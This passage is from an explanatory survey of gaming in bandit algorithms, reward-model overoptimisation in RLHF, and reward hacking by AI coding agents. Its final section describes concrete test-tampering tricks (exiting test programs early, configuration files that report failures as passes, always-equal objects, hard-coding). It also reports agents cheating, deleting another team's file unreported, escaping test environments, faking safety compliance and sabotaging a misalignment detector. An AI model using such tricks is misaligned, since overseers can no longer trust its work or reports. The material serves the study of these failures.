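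For two advertisers and a mechanism that doesn't randomise, they prove that the platform must keep exploration separate from exploitation. If a click in some round could influence later choices, bids can't affect which advertiser the platform shows in that round, so it has to choose advertisements regardless of their value. Over T rounds, regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), compared with √T for the best ordinary algorithms. For a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (Narahari, 2017) avoids this penalty by not counting the loss from advertisers who are almost as good as the best, and the remaining regret grows only with log T.

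*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) applies a second-price auction to companies that sell access to language models. Suppose two companies offer equally good answers. One has costs of $0.01 per token and charges $0.06, while the other has costs of $0.04 and charges $0.07. A user would pay $0.06 per token at these prices, but price competition could lower this to $0.04. The proposed platform grades answers, keeps every company that might still meet the user's quality threshold, and gradually directs queries to the cheapest of them. The platform pays a company an amount that depends on the other companies' bids, so the company has no reason to overstate its costs.

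In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, the most competitive provider's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and threshold. The analysis treats the quality of each provider's answers as fixed, so it doesn't cover a provider that saves money by giving worse answers later, or one that tunes its model to please the platform's grader.

### Listing the same item many times

Because a bandit algorithm tries every new arm, a seller can get more trial picks by listing copies of the same item. In the marketplace example, UCB gives the weaker seller about 120 picks before settling on the better seller. With 100 identical listings, the weaker seller would get about 12,000.

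*Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) proves that under UCB1, a standard version of UCB, a seller can always gain by adding more copies. If sellers keep doing so, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and the algorithm fails to learn. Platforms can search for duplicates and ban their owners, but this can be expensive and can get innocent sellers banned.

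One remedy is to pick a seller at random, then choose among that seller's items. This makes copies useless, but poor sellers get as much business as good ones. Shin and colleagues use UCB twice, first to choose a seller based on the combined results of all the seller's items, and then to choose one of those items. Copies no longer attract extra trials, and they make it harder for the algorithm to find the seller's own best item. Regret is of order ln T if sellers respond rationally. A slower version keeps it to about √T × ln T even if some sellers still copy their items endlessly.

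*Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (2023) extends the analysis to sellers who are uncertain how good their own items are. Its method explores first, then commits to an arm, with an added restarting round, and matches the regret of the two-stage UCB.

The two-stage method relies on the platform knowing which seller owns each item. A seller with 100 accounts would look like 100 sellers. Copying also doesn't necessarily leave a seller worse off, so Shin and colleagues suggest a tiny listing fee to discourage it.

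### Clickbait

A creator can also exaggerate what a visitor will find after clicking. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) models creators who want as many clicks as possible. Each creator chooses a click rate s by making the headline more or less tempting, but can't change μ, the average value to people who click.

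In one of their examples, the platform's benefit from showing an item is sμ − 5(s − μ)², where s is the click rate and μ is the item's quality. The platform gains from clicks but loses when a headline promises much more or less than the item delivers. For an item with μ = 0.8, the ideal click rate is 0.88, which gives the platform 0.672. If the creator writes a headline that everyone clicks, so that s = 1, the platform gets only 0.6.

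Even perfect knowledge doesn't solve this problem. If an algorithm knows every μ and always shows the best item, that item's creator has no reason to avoid clickbait. The same may be true if the algorithm also knows every click rate and picks the item with the highest benefit. If the next-best item has μ = 0.7, its benefit is at most about 0.515, so the algorithm picks the best item even when it has its worst clickbait headline.

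The proposed algorithm, UCB-S, permanently drops an item when its click rate is clearly too high or too low for its value. It allows for uncertainty in its estimates of click rate and value, so it rarely drops an honest creator by mistake. In every equilibrium, creators choose click rates close to what the platform wants, and regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. But each creator chooses a click rate once, at the start, so the model doesn't cover a creator who builds a good record with honest headlines and then switches to clickbait.

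### False descriptions

Many recommendation systems use a *contextual* bandit, which uses information about each arm to choose between them. A seller might report an item's features, for example, and the algorithm might predict its reward as a weighted sum of them. In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues let arms report false features in every round, although the rewards still depend on the true ones. They prove that standard algorithms such as LinUCB, which applies UCB to weighted sums, have regret proportional to T in every equilibrium unless random choice would already do well. The algorithm can't tell the arms apart because they all report features that make them look like excellent matches.

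Their remedy resembles the screening of clickbait. The algorithm adds up the rewards it expected from an arm's reports and compares the total with the rewards it received. If the shortfall is too large to be due to chance, it never picks that arm again. When the algorithm knows the correct weights, it allows a shortfall of 2√(n ln T) after n picks in a run of T rounds. With a million rounds, it would catch an arm that exaggerates by 0.1 each time after about 5,500 picks. An arm that exaggerates by only 0.01 could continue for about 550,000 picks, so honesty is only approximately the best strategy.

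The proof for known weights also assumes that arms never make themselves look worse than they are. An arm that did so in rounds it would win anyway could build up credit and use it to exaggerate later. A second version of the algorithm does not need to be given the weights, but *MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) objects that its proof assumes there is a set of weights under which each arm's false reports still predict its true rewards. Under that assumption, any arm would pass the check.

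*COBRA* (2025) studies a similar problem and defines an algorithm as *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is an equilibrium. According to Li and Zhong, COBRA compares an optimistic estimate for each arm with a pessimistic one based on the other arms' histories, but its guarantee relies on an assumption that can fail when several arms misreport at once.

### Choosing one winner

Sometimes the principal wants to find the best arm rather than earn the highest reward along the way. Li and Zhong's example is a hiring platform with a fixed number of interviews. Candidates may falsify the profiles they submit, but their interview scores depend on their real abilities.

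A standard approach directs interviews to the candidates whose profiles make their scores most informative about everyone else. False profiles can then keep the best candidate from getting an interview. In Li and Zhong's example, the candidates' true scores are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.45, and they report these profiles:

| Candidate | True score | Reported profile |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.5 | (0, 1/2, 1/6) |
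| Rival A | 0.45 | (0, 0.9, 0) |
| Rival B | 0.45 | (0, 0, 0.9) |

The best candidate's profile is a weighted combination of the rivals' profiles, so the method can learn all it needs by interviewing only the rivals. From their interviews, it estimates a weight of 0.5 on each of the last two features. These weights fit the rivals' scores exactly, so the rivals pass any consistency test, but the weights predict a score of only 0.33 for the best candidate. However, the best candidate must also submit a misleading profile, with no obvious reason to do so. The example therefore shows how the method can fail, but not that rational candidates would make it fail.

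MESHA, the proposed alternative, interviews all remaining candidates equally often. After each stage, it removes anyone whose profile clearly predicts better scores than they achieved, then keeps roughly the better half. The chance of a bad choice falls exponentially as the number of interviews grows. But in a case Li and Zhong use for comparison, with 16 candidates, four features and a tolerance of 0.1, this guarantee applies only after more than seven billion interviews. MESHA did well in their simulations, but with far less theoretical backing. An employer could also ignore the profiles and halve the field on interview scores alone. Candidates would then gain nothing by falsifying their profiles, but the employer would lose any useful information in honest ones.

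### Why bandits can be both robust and exploitable

These results are compatible because they allow arms to do different things. A seller who inflates ratings has to keep spending to maintain the boost, because each new honest rating dilutes it. The basic models treat copies, clickbait and false features as free, so their effects don't fade in the same way. Lowering a rival's ratings isn't free, but the attacker seldom has to do it once the algorithm rarely picks the rival.

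Feng and colleagues assume that arms care only about how often the algorithm picks them, so the arms have no reason to withhold value. Arms that profit from the value they withhold may prefer to be picked less often and make a larger profit each time.

Collusion also depends on what the arms can observe. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins) studies workers who can do worse than usual or make a costly effort to do better. The workers don't know whom the algorithm picks in other rounds or how many rounds have passed, so they can't coordinate an even split. UCB and ε-greedy then have an equilibrium in which the best workers perform at their highest level. The basic version assumes that at least two workers can reach that level and that everyone knows what it is. Even if workers behave irrationally, the principal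 earns nearly as much as the best honest worker would provide on average. Algorithms that support collusion among workers who can watch each other can therefore encourage effort when the workers are isolated.

### Little evidence from real platforms

Almost all of this research consists of theorems and simulations. Jun and colleagues tested their attacks on artificial rewards, and Feng and colleagues tested inflated ratings the same way. In the clickbait and false-feature studies, simulated arms adjusted their strategies over repeated runs. Rontogiannis and colleagues used real language models but didn't observe companies bidding for real customers.

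The field evidence mostly shows that sellers and creators could game these systems. Kleine Buening and colleagues reproduce misleading headlines and pictures from Bing News, Airbnb, YouTube and Facebook Marketplace, and Shin and colleagues point to the duplicate-content policies of YouTube and Google's AdSense. Feng and colleagues cite field experiments in which people given incentives to try something tended to rate it more highly. None of these examples measures how much business a bandit algorithm redirected, or how much this harmed the platform and its users.

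## Exploiting reward models learned from human preferences

Gaming is easier to study in AI training than on a marketplace, because a developer can train the same chatbot many times and score every answer it gives. Many such experiments involve reward models fitted to human preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that developers now mostly train models for mathematics and programming on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. No program can check whether a counselling reply or a short story is good, so preference-based reward models remain useful for such tasks.

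### From comparisons to a reward

The usual process has three steps.

1. The starting model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer repeats this for thousands of prompts.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices. The *Bradley–Terry* formula converts the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A:

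   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then uses the scores to get better answers. *Best-of-n* selection samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* changes the policy. In a common version called GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The usual objective also subtracts a KL penalty.

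Error enters in the first two steps. People may prefer an answer that only looks better. Their comparisons also cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. And the choices don't show why people made them, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of helpfulness. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same choices, however many choices the developer collects.

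Optimisation selects the answers that the reward model scores highest, and these are more likely to be overrated, just as the top scorers on a test are more likely to have been lucky. A larger search turns up more extreme cases.

### How quality rises and then falls

Tracking this with human raters would take a huge number of ratings, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the *gold reward*, stands in for the true objective. They used this gold model to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these judgements. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy.

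The gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The stage at which a rising proxy score goes with a falling true score is called *overoptimisation*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy has a gold reward of zero. A higher α means a larger early gain, and a higher β means that the gain disappears sooner. Both depend on the proxy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

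- For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone.
- For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β × e^(α/β − 1).

The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose that α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and that β is 0.25 for both. These values are invented, but they reproduce the general pattern:

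| KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 4.0 | 148 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10.0 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 16.4 | 38 million | −0.06 | 1.01 |

Best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and reinforcement learning at 16.4. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be far too loose or too tight for the other.

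The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, scored well on both.

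Larger proxies had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because with fewer the proxies hardly beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, while collecting four times as many improved it substantially. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

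Ordinary random error (regressional failure) can't explain the fall in gold reward, since it normally only slows the rise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure, which occurs on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Their setup also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want, so it may understate the problem in practice.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

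Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on the reweighting formula from the three-output example, in which optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by e^(b × score). Rearranging this gives

score = (1/b) × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit the choices, so the policy acts as its own reward model.

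In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of the gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones.

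Performance rose and then fell with all three methods. With weak penalties, it peaked after about a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody has compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two votes between the first and second, one for each. Any policy that gives these two answers equal probability fits the data perfectly, even if it gives almost all its probability to the third. In practice, nearly all possible answers are, like the third, never compared.

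### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data quantity. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

Their model treats the true quality of answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A KL budget of K lets the policy pick the best of about e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. If a fraction p of answers is relevant to a particular prompt, the policy can at most pick the best of about 2pM. The best of m draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which leads to the bound

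gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt. The data then limit the gain to 4.2σ, and a KL budget above 8.7 doesn't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to only 4.7σ and the useful budget to 11.0. In best-of-n sampling, where the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, using the larger budget means sampling about ten times as many answers. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the budget K in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

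The theorem gives an upper bound on the gain in true quality, but doesn't predict that quality will fall. The proof uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true quality given the data, to show that a policy can achieve gains of this order. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers expected quality. Real reward models can give unfamiliar answers wrong scores that don't account for uncertainty, so optimising them can lower quality.

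In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold reward across all amounts of optimisation. When the labels always matched the gold model's ranking, a curve based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the curve explained 95% to 96%.

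These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply. A curve proportional to M explained only about half of the variation. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain log M fitted almost as well and was slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiments used no human raters, and they reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. The researchers located each peak using the gold reward, so a developer who wants to stop at the peak still needs an independent measure of quality.

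### Length, style and confidence

According to Wang and colleagues, the most common form of reward hacking exploits writing style, especially length. Policies pad their answers with repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also looks at paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

A reward model can also be biased *against* length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five reward models preferred correct solutions to school mathematics problems over incorrect ones. One model, from AllenAI, did so 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise but only 56% when it was verbose. Another model, DeBERTa, showed the opposite pattern, with 50% for concise solutions and 84% for verbose ones. A correction for length raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions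 to 76%, but it lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on them to 47% without improving its accuracy on concise ones.

Removing one bias can also push a model toward another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the trained model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty must have caused the change.

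A developer could easily miss this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. To tell them apart, the developer has to optimise against the corrected reward and then check several traits in the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published studies of corrections, none of which reported enough evidence to show that the correction had worked.

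In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a handwritten formula that rewarded it only for style, measured by citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%.

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and point out that the formula doesn't penalise a reply without an answer. A simpler explanation is that the model may have run out of space, because the formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, while the system cut replies off at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the answer was supposed to come last. The experiment was a single training run and its reward was not a learned model, so it provides little evidence about how often such failures happen with reward models.

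### Editing a reward model

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test of 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. Each pair contains a sound answer and a flawed one. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, lawyers prepared the sound answers and an AI model added one flaw to each, such as a fake authority or a missing step in the reasoning. The two versions in these pairs are almost equally long, so a preference for length can't explain the results.

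Overall, eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher than the flawed one in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs, but some had severe weaknesses. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one model scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

HARVE, the proposed remedy, edits a reward model without retraining it. These models represent a prompt and answer as a long list of numbers h, and compute the score w·h using a fixed list of weights w. HARVE takes pairs that the model ranks wrongly and averages the difference between the flawed and the sound answer's numbers. This gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, that the model wrongly rewards. The method then changes the weights to

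new w = w − a(w·v)v

If w = (3, 2) and v = (0, 1), setting a = 1 gives (3, 0), so the second feature no longer affects the score. Setting a = 1.25 gives (3, −0.5), so that feature lowers the score. When there are several patterns, HARVE removes all their directions together. The best value of a was above 1 for all eight models.

Liu and colleagues report that HARVE raised the preference for sound answers by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the patterns it targeted, but their results for individual models average about 24 points. On the other patterns, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points. Nobody has yet shown that the edited models remain reliable in training, where a policy could learn to exploit any remaining weaknesses.

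### Writing new penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues address this search directly with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers together with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one new penalty to a list. A second model checks every answer against the list, and the reward becomes

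reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

The method drops a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it, so the reward is an adaptive rule. Baldo and colleagues tested it on clinical counselling and creative writing, using separate benchmarks to measure quality:

| Task and training reward | Best benchmark score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
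| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

In both tasks, the reward model gave higher scores to the policy trained without the penalties, even though that policy was worse. Without the penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Each habit may be harmless in a single answer, which makes it hard to detect for a reward model that scores answers one at a time.

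Baldo and colleagues also added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the known habits to the reward model's training data. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a policy trained against the new version exploited it through mostly different habits. Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared. The benchmarks also rely on AI judges, which may share some of the reward model's preferences.

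Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, change the target on a schedule instead. A copy of the untrained model compares pairs of stories on a list of criteria. Every 100 steps, a new criterion joins the list and gets half the total weight. The policy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas training on a fixed list levelled off after a few hundred. People preferred stories from the policy trained on the changing list to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

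### What a KL limit can do

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty mainly made training settle closer to the starting policy, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

Stopping early still helps if the policy would otherwise go past the peak, but where the peak falls depends on the reward model, the amount of data and the optimisation method. Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL limit gives little protection if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors.

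### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Another defence is to train several reward models and average their scores, so that an answer can't win by fooling just one of them. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error for J models as

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

where σ² is the variance of each model's error and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five models with independent errors reduce the variance to 0.2σ². If ρ is 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.6σ², and no number of further models can get it below 0.5σ².

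Averaging reward models helps even less when a policy searches for high scores. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the best-scoring of n answers is overrated by at most √(2v log n) on average. For 1,000 answers, this bound is 3.7σ with one model, where σ² is that model's v. It falls to 1.7σ when averaging five models with independent errors, but only to 2.9σ if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

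Earlier experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Afrin and Shihab summarise, support this account. Ensembles often reduced overoptimisation, especially when their members differed before learning from preferences. But the members still shared some errors, which policies exploited.

*Pessimistic* scoring gives an answer less credit when the reward models disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are versions or approximations of one formula:

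pessimistic score = −(1/b) × log(average of e^(−b × score))

Again, 1/b is the weight on the KL penalty. The result approaches the ordinary average as b approaches zero, and the lowest score in the ensemble as b grows without limit. For small b, it is roughly the average minus b/2 times the variance.

Suppose three reward models score one answer 2, 2 and −1, and all score another answer 0.9. The first answer has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.9. With b = 1, its pessimistic score falls below 0.9, so the second answer wins. This helps if the two high scores were mistakes, but if the low score was the mistake, the developer loses a better answer.

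Pessimism also depends on the models disagreeing when they are wrong. If all three overrate confident answers by the same amount, their scores agree and the formula applies no discount. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal such an error, because the scores would be the same if the answers really were that much better. Detecting it requires outside evidence of quality, and a single outside judge isn't enough, because its errors look exactly like errors the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check of correctness and a separate AI judge.

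## Exploiting tests and automatic graders in the training of AI agents

For programming and mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the result. For example, a model writes code, and the developer runs *unit tests*, which compare the code's output with the correct output for a few chosen inputs. The model receives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. This method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Developers use it to train *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor and a command line.

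A unit test can't reward flattery or length, but it doesn't check how the code managed to pass. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that training therefore reinforces cheating that reaches the right result as strongly as legitimate work that does.

### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a task is so hard that a model's honest attempts almost always fail, but in one attempt out of 200, the model adds a line that makes the test program exit early with a success code. Under GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same task, this exploit can spread in four steps.

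1. The model writes 16 attempts. The chance that at least one contains the exploit is 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or about 8%.
2. When one does, it earns 1 and the other 15 earn 0. GRPO usually measures an attempt's lead over the group average in standard deviations, and here the lead is 3.9. If half the attempts had passed, each pass would have had a lead of only 1, so a lone success gets an unusually strong push.
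3. Training makes the exploit more likely, and later groups contain it more often.
4. Eventually almost every attempt uses it. All 16 then earn the same reward, none stands above the average, and nothing pushes the model back towards honest work.

An exploit spreads faster when honest work passes less often. Under the simple update from the refund example, each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by e raised to its lead in average reward over honest work. If the exploit always passes and honest attempts pass 90% of the time, the lead is 0.1, and the exploit takes about 53 rounds to grow from one attempt in 200 to half of all attempts. If honest attempts pass 1% of the time, it takes about six rounds. Agents therefore learn to cheat fastest on tasks that are broken or impossible.

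A model can't learn a trick this way without trying it at least once, but training involves many attempts. A trick that turns up once in a million attempts has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 500,000. The research group Geodesic calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer" and studies how much the outcome depends on the model's tendencies before this training.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on documents about the software that runs the tests, then put them through 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard programming tasks. In all four, the pass rate on the ordinary check rose above that on a stricter check not used in the reward. Known tricks explained most of the gap. The models also settled on different tricks, as one would expect if each had amplified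 whatever it happened to find first.

### Weak checks and altered checks

An agent can exploit a weak check without changing it. If the only test of a sorting program is that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, the agent can write a program that always returns 1, 2, 3, which programmers call hard-coding. The agent can also alter the check, for instance by editing the test file so that a wrong answer counts as right. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems in which agents can easily do either. Modern agents do both, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

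Hu and colleagues looked for three tricks that interfere with the check. A submission can end the test program before it records a failure. It can also include a configuration file that makes the test software report failures as passes, or return an object that the programming language treats as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the correct answer succeeds. The last trick is a borderline case of interference, since the tests run exactly as written.

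The researchers' stricter check blocks all three tricks by running the solution in a separate process and comparing its output with the right answer as plain text. But it uses the same test inputs, so hard-coded answers still pass. Two of the four models kept passing the check mainly this way.

In the best-known early case, an agent exploited its reward without any tampering. In 2016 OpenAI trained it to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, even though it crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way.

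Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a text version of a similar race from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. Some of the puzzles have two scores, an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. In the race, the agent earns reward by stepping onto arrow tiles around a circuit. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto one arrow and back off it, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth.

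This wasn't a successful exploit, although it looks like the boat in the lagoon. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.1. The prompts also left out the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which suggests that part of the failure was confusion about the task. The other Qwen model still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 48.4 without any explanation.

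Çağatan and Zhao found better evidence of gaming when they trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the observed reward. That reward rose, while the hidden reward failed to improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let the models settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they had tried the safe one. Prompting the models to explore and adding randomness did not solve the problem.

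### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for leading models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

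| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking among the best models is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps full editorial control, although it also runs private evaluations for AI developers.

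Each benchmark measures how often models cheat in its own set of situations that offer a chance to do so. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and Grok had a rate of 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 earlier models. A low rate can come from a better model or from a test that prompts less cheating, so rates are mainly useful for comparing models on the same benchmark.

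TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents get many chances to cheat each day and that the rate of cheating should be very close to zero. Even if an agent has only a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, independent of the others, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

### What else the habit brings

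When a model is rewarded for cheating on a coding test, the larger worry is what else it learns, since the cheating itself may do little harm. In 2026, agents from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also got out of test environments and reached real outside systems.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. Without being trained to, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

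Further training on human feedback only partly fixed this. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem. A team at the UK AI Security Institute has since reproduced some of the effect outside a company's own training system (Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

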